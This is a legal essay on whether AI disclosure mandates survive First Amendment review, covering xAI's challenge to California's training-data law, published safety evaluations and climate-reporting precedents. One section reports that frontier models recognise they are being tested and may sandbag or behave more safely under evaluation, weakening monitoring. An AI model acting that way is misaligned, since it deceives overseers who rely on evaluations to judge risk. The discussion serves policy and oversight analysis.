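On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people decide which company's model to use. For example, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, which is not a political question. The passage on bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and Bernal found nothing in the statute itself intended to influence what models say.

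Bernal then had to choose between the two less demanding tests. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He was not convinced that the summaries would be useless to all consumers, but he thought later evidence might show that they were of little use or that the law required too much. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to prevail.

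His reason for not applying *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. In the 2019 Berkeley phone case, that court expressly held that *Zauderer* can apply even when the government isn't trying to prevent deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology makes this point in its brief. If the appeals court agrees, the appeal could strengthen California's position.

### The appeal

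xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It repeated that the summaries propose no transaction and that it has no economic motive to publish them. It also compared them to the reports in *X Corp.*, because developers must explain the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning. And it tried to distinguish *Stolfi*, where companies reported to an agency instead of posting the information themselves.

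MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports California's reply that information to help consumers choose between AI models is "classic commercial speech". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compared the summaries to ingredient labels and pointed out that xAI's own lawyer had used the same analogy at a hearing to support the company's trade-secret claim. The group also addressed *X Corp.*, arguing that a developer can explain why it cleans its data without taking sides on any issue. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organization's brief, which asks for relaxed review of any law that helps the public get accurate information about commercial products.

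The state has the stronger argument under current Ninth Circuit law. If a drugmaker's reasons for raising a price are commercial, it is hard to classify a developer's reasons for cleaning a dataset differently. xAI is right that Koh treated laws requiring reports to an agency as a separate category, but she did so to suggest that those laws might deserve less strict review. The test she applied came mostly from cases like the Berkeley case, in which businesses had to give information directly to the people they dealt with.

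The Ninth Circuit set the case for argument in November 2026 and had apparently not decided it by early December. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears among legal experts that a win for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undo transparency laws well beyond this one. Other laws would be fairly safe if the judges ruled only that California had asked for too much detail. But if they ruled that a required disclosure is commercial speech only when it proposes a sale, SB 53's published frameworks and risk summaries would face strict scrutiny in the state where most of the large developers are based.

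### Evaluations of models on sale

The case for treating a required report as commercial speech is strongest when people can buy the model it covers. Suppose a hospital is choosing between Larkfield's model and a competitor's, and plans to connect the one it picks to its network. It would want to know that an outsider got past Larkfield's safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts. Because that finding concerns a named product on the market and could change the hospital's decision, it is at least as closely tied to a sale as a summary of training data is.

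Larkfield could answer that nobody commissioned the report for buyers. A student who uses the model for homework loses nothing when it helps a stranger attack a distant hospital. Oregon's legislature wanted buyers to get better prices, whereas the laws on frontier models aim to protect everyone, including people who have never used one.

Appeals courts have treated disclosures about harm to outsiders in different ways. Vermont required labels on lamps containing mercury so that people would dispose of them safely, which mainly protects the public rather than the buyer. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit treated the labels as commercial speech and upheld them under *Zauderer*.

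The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). A federal rule required some companies to disclose, to the regulator and on their own websites, if they had not found their products to be free of minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the statements were not part of an advertisement or label, and held that the rule failed even the *Central Hudson* test. Requiring companies to post about their products' part in distant harm is uncomfortably close to what Illinois requires. The case would matter most for the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could probably challenge a federal law in Washington, D.C.

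Legislators can strengthen a report's connection to a sale. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to tie disclosures to AI products and to information that helps users evaluate a model. A law might require a separate section for each model on sale, under the name customers know, and include a finding that hospitals and banks need the results to choose a supplier safely. However, publishing the report on a plain page of regulatory filings, which would help the state answer the billing-envelope objection, would make it look less like information for buyers.

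The Illinois audit has a different link to customers. It compares what Larkfield did with what it publicly promised, and the Ninth Circuit accepted in *X Corp.* that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. If Larkfield advertises its safety framework to win business, a report that it broke the framework corrects that advertising, which is close to what *Zauderer* originally allowed. The argument that the report is commercial speech is weaker if Larkfield publishes the framework only because the law requires it and never mentions it to customers.

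Massachusetts would require the evaluator to publish its report, and the evaluator isn't selling the model. An independent review of someone else's product normally gets full First Amendment protection, even if the reviewer earns a living from reviews. An evaluator that sued over its duty to publish might therefore have a better argument for strict scrutiny than Larkfield would if it sued over its link.

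### Courts outside the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit's rulings will bind trial judges hearing challenges to California's laws, but not those hearing challenges to the mandates in Illinois or Massachusetts. Massachusetts is in the First Circuit, which has been more willing to uphold disclosure laws. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), that court considered a Maine law requiring companies that manage drug benefits to disclose conflicts of interest and financial information to the health plans that hired them. The controlling opinion called the free-speech claim "completely without merit" and the requirement a routine disclosure of economically significant information. A state lawyer defending AI evaluations in Boston would surely begin with *Rowe*. Larkfield would reply that Maine's disclosures went to business partners under existing contracts, while a catastrophic-risk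 report goes to the public.

Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where a developer could cite *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006). An Illinois law required retailers to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. Although the games were for sale and the sticker was meant for buyers, the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the requirement because deciding which games deserved the sticker was a matter of opinion. So even a report closely tied to a sale may face strict scrutiny in Illinois if a judge thinks its contents are subjective.

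### A model that nobody can buy

Suppose Larkfield has trained a much stronger model and uses it only internally, to write code and design experiments. The risk reports and evaluations in the Massachusetts bill would cover it. The public may most need to hear about models like this, since nobody outside the company can test them.

Reports on internal models are the hardest to classify as commercial speech. *Stolfi* concerned drugs on the market, and AB 2013 covers only systems that the public can use. No customer is deciding whether to buy Larkfield's internal model, so a report on it does not inform any actual transaction.

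The state could argue that a report on an internal model informs potential customers. Developers often release a version of an internal model later, or use a strong model to train the ones they sell. If Larkfield planned to launch the model in three months, future customers would learn a good deal about the product from an evaluation. But the argument depends on Larkfield's plans, and it fails if the company has decided never to sell the model, perhaps because the evaluation showed how dangerous it was.

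Massachusetts might argue instead that customers care how their supplier behaves. A bank, for example, might not want to rely on a company that could lose control of its own research system. Customers probably do care, but this is the kind of reasoning that xAI's lawyers warn about. In their example, a state could demand a company's internal analysis of a future product on the theory that some buyer might find it interesting. If concern about a supplier's general conduct is enough to make a report commercial, it is hard to think of a report on a company that would not be commercial.

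A better defense would not depend on whether the report is commercial speech. Under the approach Koh preferred, a factual report to a government agency doesn't face strict scrutiny merely because it is noncommercial. Her example was the tax form on which charities describe their work and finances. The form is public and has nothing to do with selling. Massachusetts could have the evaluator send its findings on internal models to the Attorney General, who could then decide what to publish. Illinois and California need the commercial label less here because their internal-use summaries already go only to state agencies.

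Requiring a separate report on internal models would also help Massachusetts. The Supreme Court held in *Riley* that commercial speech receives full First Amendment protection when it is "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech. Larkfield could invoke that rule against a single report covering both its released and internal models. If the law required two reports, a court could strike down the requirement for internal models and leave the other in force. To keep the internal requirement, Massachusetts would have to defend it under strict scrutiny. The state could at least assert a serious interest, since these laws try to prevent mass deaths.

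### Testing what a model says

Developers have one more argument against the commercial label. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects what AI models write. Part of the argument is that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails, much as a newspaper editor does. If that is right, an evaluation of the guardrails is a report on editorial choices, and it begins to look like the reports on content moderation in *X Corp.*

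Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's words are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that they are. The parties later settled. Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong, and relies mainly on the public's right to receive information from any source. That right does little to help a developer that wants to keep an evaluation private, because publishing the evaluation gives the public more information.

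Even if a model's answers are protected speech, many evaluation findings have little to do with editorial choices. A model that breaks into a practice network is running commands on a computer, and a test of that skill is more like a crash test than a book review. Larkfield also didn't choose the 12 failures. It wanted the model to refuse all 100 times, so the report describes how well Larkfield's safeguards work rather than what Larkfield believes.

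The argument is stronger for tests of which questions a model will answer. If an evaluator reported that the model answers detailed questions about dangerous viruses, Larkfield might reply that it chose to allow this because medical researchers need the answers. The report would then be a criticism of Larkfield's decision about which information to share. Larkfield could compare itself to a science textbook publisher that the state had ordered to post an outsider's review of its judgment, and a court would very likely strike down such an order.

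States can draw some support from earlier rulings in *Moody*, in which the appeals courts for Texas and Florida treated requirements that platforms publish their moderation policies as rules about commercial speech, although moderation itself can be expressive. The Supreme Court later set aside both judgments for other reasons. A legislature could stay close to those rulings by asking what Larkfield's policy on virus questions is and how often the model follows it. Its legal position would be much weaker if it asked an evaluator whether the policy was good, and weaker still if it ordered tests for political bias, which the current mandates on catastrophic risk don't require.

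## Whether evaluation results are factual and uncontroversial

If a court decides that Larkfield's evaluation is commercial speech, the state will ask for the lenient *Zauderer* test, which covers only disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". An evaluation report includes test scores, findings about the company's conduct, and forecasts of disaster, and courts disagree on what "uncontroversial" means.

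The xAI appeal may not settle the question. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI has dropped its argument that California's training-data summaries are controversial or not factual, so the Ninth Circuit could rule without saying much about either requirement.

### What *Zauderer* decided

Philip Zauderer, the Ohio lawyer, aimed his advertisement at women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement mentioned "legal fees" but not court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it obvious that many readers wouldn't know the difference, so it didn't require Ohio to prove this with a survey.

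Justice White reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" constitutional interest in leaving out a particular fact. He contrasted Ohio's rule with laws that dictate what people must profess about "politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion". Ohio had only required lawyers to add factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of their services to their advertisements.

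White used those words to describe what Ohio had done, and he didn't define them. Later courts turned them into a requirement, and for three decades many treated "uncontroversial" as meaning little more than "accurate."

In the 2018 pregnancy-center case, Justice Thomas gave two reasons for not applying *Zauderer* to California's notice about free or low-cost services. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that the notice didn't concern the centers' own services and that it mentioned abortion, which Thomas called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Nobody disputed that the state's services existed. Stenz (2019) points out that other courts had considered only whether a disclosure was true, while under this ruling even an indisputable fact could fall outside the test.

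Thomas didn't explain how to tell a controversial fact from an uncontroversial one. Shiffrin (2020) argues in *Compelled Speech and the Irrelevance of Controversy* that courts should worry about how the government words a disclosure, not whether its facts are controversial. Hartstein (2025) applies seven possible readings of "uncontroversial" to the cases since 2018 in *A True Fact Should Not Be Controversial* and finds no consensus. In a February 2026 brief supporting a petition from the Ninth Circuit, the State of West Virginia (2026) and ten other states urged the Supreme Court to clarify the test.

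Thomas did add that the Court wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A state defending AI evaluations would certainly quote that passage. But published evaluations of frontier models have not been long accepted, and the part about commercial products still leaves open what counts as uncontroversial.

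### Three meanings of "controversial"

Larkfield might call a finding controversial because it touches on a political fight, because experts dispute it, or because it makes the company look bad. Courts have responded very differently to these objections.

The Ninth Circuit has read the pregnancy-center ruling narrowly on political controversy. *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) concerned a city notice warning phone buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra while it was on might exceed federal radiation guidelines. The court held that a true statement doesn't become controversial just because someone can connect it to a controversial issue, and that shops could post the notice without taking sides in "a heated political controversy".

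The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). A Securities and Exchange Commission rule would have required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares, a practice that politicians argue about. The court treated a company's reason as a fact that the company could report without defending buybacks in general. The challengers still won, because the commission had not properly answered comments about the rule's costs and benefits.

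The D.C. Circuit was much less tolerant in the conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Companies that couldn't show their minerals were conflict-free had to report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The majority thought this made a company accept moral blame for a war. One judge dissented because the law gave the phrase a precise definition. The majority replied that if a definition were enough, the government could define any slogan and make companies apply it to themselves. The court struck down only the requirement to use the phrase, so companies still had to report where their minerals came from.

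AI safety is also a political issue, but Larkfield can report that its safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts without taking a position on whether AI threatens humanity or whether Congress should regulate it. If the law required Larkfield to label the model "unsafe", the requirement would look more like the one in the conflict minerals case.

Scientific disputes are a greater danger to these mandates. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer. One of them, acrylamide, forms when people roast coffee or fry potatoes. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning. The warning called the chemical "known to the State of California to cause cancer". This was true in the sense that the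 state had listed it, but reputable scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in people. A shopper reading the warning would think the matter was settled.

A year later the same court decided *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, about the weedkiller glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that it probably wasn't. California drafted a warning that named both agencies and accurately reported their conclusions. Over a dissent, the court still refused to apply *Zauderer* because it thought the warning's overall message was that glyphosate is unsafe.

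The glyphosate ruling is probably the worst precedent for a state defending a published evaluation, because methods for evaluating AI are even less settled than toxicology. The state's best answer is that those cases concerned what a substance does to people in general. A count of what happened when someone tested a particular product leaves much less to dispute.

Harm to the seller's reputation is the weakest ground for calling a disclosure controversial. The Food and Drug Administration ordered cigarette makers to print eleven warnings with pictures, including one of a woman with a large tumor on her neck. In *RJ Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the warnings met the *Zauderer* test, because a picture can be factual even if it provokes fear or disgust. Under that court's definition, a statement is controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject is a live political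 dispute, so lost sales alone don't make a warning controversial. The D.C. Circuit had rejected an earlier set of cigarette images in 2012, partly because it thought they were meant to provoke emotion rather than inform.

Even so, damage to the speaker seems to influence judges. In the glyphosate case, part of the objection was that the warning contradicted the sellers' own beliefs about their product. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that courts informally distinguish disclosures that suggest a product is harmful from those that simply explain how it works. If they are right, judges may be more suspicious of a count like "12 of 100" than of a training-data summary, even though the count is more precise.

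### Five sentences from an evaluation

A report on Larkfield's model might contain these five sentences, which run roughly from fact to judgment:

1. "The model completed 31 of 40 practice break-ins."
2. "The safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts."
3. "The developer did not run the test it promised."
4. "The residual risk is low."
5. "We disagree with the developer's risk assessment."

A court would very likely accept the score of 31 out of 40 as factual because it reports something that happened. Larkfield's best objection would be that the score is misleading. The Ninth Circuit held in the Berkeley case that a literally true statement can still fail the test if it is misleading. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought people would take the phone notice to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket is dangerous. Critics such as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) complain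 that the court let the notice stand because someone could read it as "technically correct".

A score can overstate or understate a model's skill. The practice networks may be easier to break into than a well-defended hospital's network, or the testers may have given the model poor tools. The evaluator can mostly avoid misleading readers by describing the networks, the tools and the time allowed.

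A true statement about a number can leave out something important. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. If Anthropic had published the 1.97 and explained where it came from, readers could have decided for themselves how to describe it.

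Counting safeguard failures takes slightly more judgment than recording a score, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. If the model gives an attacker half the steps and then refuses to continue, graders might disagree about whether the safeguards failed. The count probably qualifies as factual and uncontroversial if the report explains the counting rule, includes some of the borderline cases that can be published without helping attackers, and says who made the attempts. Readers need that last detail because twelve successes by professional hackers don't mean that the safeguards fail for 12 percent of the public.

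"The developer did not run the test it promised" may be the damaging statement that is easiest to defend legally. If Larkfield's records contain no such test, experts have nothing to dispute. The statement also corrects something the company told the public, as Ohio's rule corrected Zauderer's advertisement. It is harder to defend if Larkfield promised only "appropriate" testing, because the auditor must then decide what was appropriate. Illinois's standard, whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, also requires some judgment of this kind. A state could reduce the problem by having the auditor list each missed commitment before giving an overall verdict.

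The statement "the residual risk is low" probably isn't factual and uncontroversial, because it is a forecast about rare events and depends on many smaller judgments. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The report supports that claim with four others, about the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately flawed training, the training it actually used and its tests of the finished models. Each of the four concludes that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reasonable people could disagree about any of them.

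Courts have been wary of ratings that require much less judgment than AI evaluations do. The "18" sticker for video games failed in Illinois because applying it took judgment. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit refused to apply *Zauderer* to a Texas law that made booksellers rate books for sexual content before selling them to schools, because a seller had to balance several factors for each rating. An AI evaluator has less to go on than a bookseller who can read the whole book, because the evaluator has to estimate what unknown attackers might do with a model next year.

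Requiring a developer to publish a favorable statement is constitutionally harder to defend than requiring an unfavorable one. Larkfield is unlikely to sue over a "low" rating, but a law that requires a rating would also require it to publish "high". The Massachusetts bill is especially vulnerable to challenge because it would make the developer write the rating in its own name. A legislature could try to make "low" factual by defining it as, for example, less than a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The conflict-minerals ruling suggests that a definition may not help, and nobody can measure such a small probability with much confidence.

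"We disagree with the developer's risk assessment" is openly an opinion, and evaluators do write such sentences. For example, METR's evaluators wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 version, that they did not think the company's report adequately supported its conclusion. Larkfield could not be expected to adopt such an opinion as its own, so the state would have to argue that by posting it Larkfield reports only what the evaluator thinks.

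### Whether "the evaluator concluded" makes an opinion a fact

The state is right in one sense, because "The evaluator concluded that the risk is high" is true if the evaluator reached that conclusion, even if the risk turns out to be tiny. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in a securities case, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). It held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although the speaker does assert as a fact that they hold it. The Court added that an opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.

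Public companies also have to file an auditor's assessment of their accounts every year, which accountants call an opinion. A state could cite this as a familiar example of a business having to circulate an outsider's professional judgment. The example isn't decisive, because courts have traditionally given the government more room to regulate securities, and accounting standards are far more settled than those for AI evaluation.

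Two proposals from legal scholars would also favor the state. Hartstein wants courts to accept purely factual disclosures and to address the concerns behind the pregnancy-center case by identifying whose message a company is passing on, as an evaluator's signature does. Shiffrin objects that the Court identified no important free-speech concern in controversial facts, and sees more of a problem when the government scripts the speech, which it does not do in an independent evaluation.

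But attribution can't always be enough, because the government could then present any opinion as a fact about who holds it. It could order Larkfield to post that a particular critic had concluded that its executives were reckless, and the statement would be true. California's glyphosate warning attributed each conclusion to the agency that had reached it, but still failed.

The state could distinguish that case. California chose which agency's warning to pass on, and most other regulators disagreed with that agency. Larkfield chooses its own evaluator, who is free to conclude that the model is safe, so the report is much less like a government message. I doubt this would persuade every Ninth Circuit panel, because the court was concerned with the impression the whole warning left on readers. Attributing a conclusion to its source probably makes the sentence factual without making it uncontroversial.

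The Massachusetts link avoids most of this difficulty, because the text of a plainly labeled link states only that an evaluation exists and where to find it. A judge might object that the link leads to an opinion, but the compelled words themselves are hard to dispute.

### How firm the results are

A court would want to know how much experts disagree. In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"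 and weren't confident that the available methods would have detected a higher risk.

They agree that the risk is "low," but for different reasons, and the difference matters in practice. If the risk is low because the models are too weak to do much harm, it could rise with the next release. Good safeguards might keep it low for longer. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the researchers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

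This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so more access might have resolved some of their doubts. METR's later study of research acceleration suggests that it wouldn't have resolved all of them. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. A developer's lawyer could fairly use both documents to argue that a risk rating is a matter of expert dispute.

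Evaluation results can also be unreliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model that recognizes a test may deliberately do badly when tested for dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or may behave more safely than it would in ordinary use.

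A model that suspects a test may still act exactly as it would have anyway, so the 96 percent figure is not the rate at which the model faked its behavior. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used a narrower measure, which was whether the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that 43 percent of the audit transcripts scored high enough to show such a connection, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

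The problem seems likely to grow. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the British findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

These findings cast more doubt on some of the five sentences than on others. The model completed 31 of 40 break-ins, whether or not it suspected a test, and a model that was holding back could presumably have completed more. The finding about the missing test depends on company records, so a model's suspicions don't affect it. "The residual risk is low" is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a model that behaved well under test will also behave well elsewhere. Tests can also overstate risk, since a model that thinks a practice hospital is fake might attack it more readily than a real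 one, so even a safeguard failure needs careful interpretation.

### Stating the uncertainty as a fact

The state can reply that an evaluator can still report an uncertain result. The evaluator can say what happened in 100 attempts, describe the conditions and add that the model appeared to suspect a test in most attempts, without claiming that the safeguards would stop 88 percent of real attacks. The evaluator observed everything in that account. The British 96 percent figure is also a measurement, though it measures a weakness in other measurements.

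METR (2026) wrote in a similar way about its tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It then gave its opinion that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A reader can accept the first two statements and still doubt the opinion, and a court could separate them just as easily.

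The glyphosate warning is the obvious objection to this reply, because California disclosed the scientific disagreement and still lost. But the warning was only a few sentences long, and the judges thought it would frighten readers despite the caveats. It also used a general dispute about a chemical to characterize every product containing it. A long evaluation has room to explain how the testers reached each result for one model. The reply is much less convincing for a two-line summary on the company's website, where "12 of 100" might appear without any of the conditions.

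Larkfield could also add its own account. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology makes this point about California's training-data law, under which developers write their own summaries and can clarify anything they think is misleading. An audited developer in Illinois doesn't write the auditor's report, but the act doesn't stop it from posting a response. Being free to respond reduces the risk that readers will be misled, but it doesn't fully answer the objection raised in the case about the utility's billing envelopes, where the pressure to respond was part of the harm.

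A legislature could require the report to separate results from opinions. The results would include scores, failure counts, missed commitments, methods and known limitations. The evaluator would put its overall rating, and any disagreement with the developer, in an opinion that it publishes itself. A court that objected to the opinion could then strike down the developer's duty to post it and leave the duty to post the results in place, as the D.C. Circuit removed one phrase from the conflict-minerals rule.

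If Larkfield sues before anyone has written a report, it will be challenging the law as a whole, and under *Moody* it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That would be hard to show if the law mostly requires results, but if it expressly requires a risk rating, Larkfield can challenge that requirement as soon as the law takes effect.

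Readers would learn less from results posted without the opinions. The most informative part of the October review was the judgment that the risk was low because the models were limited, which the public couldn't have learned from test scores. A state that requires developers to post only scores and counts would have a stronger case under *Zauderer*, but many readers wouldn't know how to interpret them. If the state wants Larkfield to post the judgment too, it should be prepared to defend that part of the requirement under *Central Hudson*.

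## Whether publication is justified and not too burdensome

Even if a court accepts that Larkfield's report is commercial speech, the state has to justify making the company publish it. *Central Hudson* requires a closer fit between a law and its purpose than *Zauderer* does, but under either test Larkfield would argue that an official could read the report in private and act on it.

### An advertising ban and a meat label

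In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop advertising that promoted electricity use. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, to save energy. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban served it, since advertising raises demand. But the Court struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for heat pumps and other equipment that might have reduced total energy use, and the commission hadn't shown that a narrower rule would fail. The vote was 8 to 1, according to the Federalist Society's case summary.

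The commission also wanted to keep electricity rates fair. The Court accepted that interest but thought the connection between advertising and fair rates was too speculative. A state could lose an AI case for the same reason if it says publication will prevent catastrophes but doesn't explain how.

In *Central Hudson*, the Court suggested that a state could require advertisements to include information about the efficiency and cost of what they offered, as a less restrictive alternative to a ban. A state could similarly argue that requiring Larkfield to publish "12 of 100" is less restrictive than forbidding it to sell the model. The state also doesn't have to choose the least restrictive means, because the Supreme Court explained in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989) that *Central Hudson* requires only a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose.

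The leading case on what counts as a good enough reason under *Zauderer* is the D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014). It concerned a 2013 federal rule that required meat labels such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". Trade associations for meatpackers and livestock producers argued that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deception, and that shoppers' interest in where a cow was born was "idle curiosity". The full court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a seller's interest in withholding facts about its product is just as small when the government has a good purpose other than preventing deception.

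The court found the government's interest substantial because of three things together. Congress had required country-of-origin labels on various goods since 1890. Shoppers wanted the information, and in one survey 71 to 73 percent said they would pay for it, although the department warned that people overstate their willingness to pay. Labels would also help in a disease outbreak. Legislators recalled that the whole cantaloupe market had collapsed after some imported melons proved to be contaminated, because shoppers couldn't tell where the melons on the shelf had come from. The court treated the fit between the interest and the law as almost automatic, since a label is an obvious way to inform people about a product.

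The choice of test probably decided the case. In dissent, Judge Brown quotes the industry's lawyer telling the court that the industry should win unless *Zauderer* applied to "any interest, no matter how articulated". In *COOL story, part 1* (2014), the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet describes "deep divides" among the judges.

A state defending AI evaluations can't cite 125 years of practice. It could collect evidence that hospitals and banks want the results. It could also adapt the cantaloupe argument by saying that if attackers were using one company's model to break into hospitals, customers of every AI company would want to know which models had failed the same test.

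### California's climate laws

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of November 9, 2026 on two California climate laws is the most useful guide so far to how a court might apply these ideas to AI. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. These include emissions from sources the company owns or controls (Scope 1), from producing the electricity and heat it buys (Scope 2), and from other indirect sources, including suppliers and customers (Scope 3). Independent providers will eventually have to check the figures, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances.

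The court estimated that California's two climate disclosure laws cover about 1,971 and 2,675 companies (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that opponents complained of massive costs as well as compelled speech.

A divided Ninth Circuit panel let California require the Scope 1 and 2 figures but held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority classified the Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* could also apply. It accepted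 the state's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. It wasn't persuaded that California should have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself.

California lost on its third interest, preventing misleading speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the evidence didn't show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

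The court applied strict scrutiny to the Scope 3 requirement because those emissions result largely from other people's conduct. Companies would have to rely on suppliers' data or industry averages, which the court thought too inaccurate to justify the requirement. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. SB 261 failed because it makes companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

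An evaluator's "12 of 100" resembles a Scope 1 figure, since it measures something Larkfield's own product did. The Massachusetts risk report is closer to SB 261, because Larkfield would have to predict how attackers might use its model and judge how much risk remains. It also has a Scope 3 problem, since most of those attackers would have no connection to the company. An estimate of how many criminals will try to misuse the model is about third parties, even if the state could answer that the model would be doing the harmful work.

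The court's preference for direct regulation has an odd result for AI. A state that can't make Larkfield publish a risk rating might still be able to ban the model's release, which would burden the company far more.

The climate ruling is preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could review it. The trial court must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, California could lose even the reporting that the Ninth Circuit approved. A legislature writing an AI mandate should state expressly that each publication duty survives if a court strikes down another.

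### Which interests need publication

A hospital can't use a report that only a regulator can see, so publication is essential if the state's aim is to inform customers. Courts have accepted that aim for meat, drugs and emissions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that buyers of AI are at a severe disadvantage, and cites researchers who warn that a system can look highly accurate while having hidden defects. A regulator could publish only a list of approved models, but neither Illinois nor Massachusetts would have an official approve models. The interest in informing customers is also a weak justification for publishing reports on models that Larkfield never sells.

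Public safety is a more important interest but depends less on publication. Giving a report privately to an official who can stop a dangerous release may do more good than publishing it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power in an emergency. Ryan notes that Massachusetts couldn't use the findings to halt AI development.

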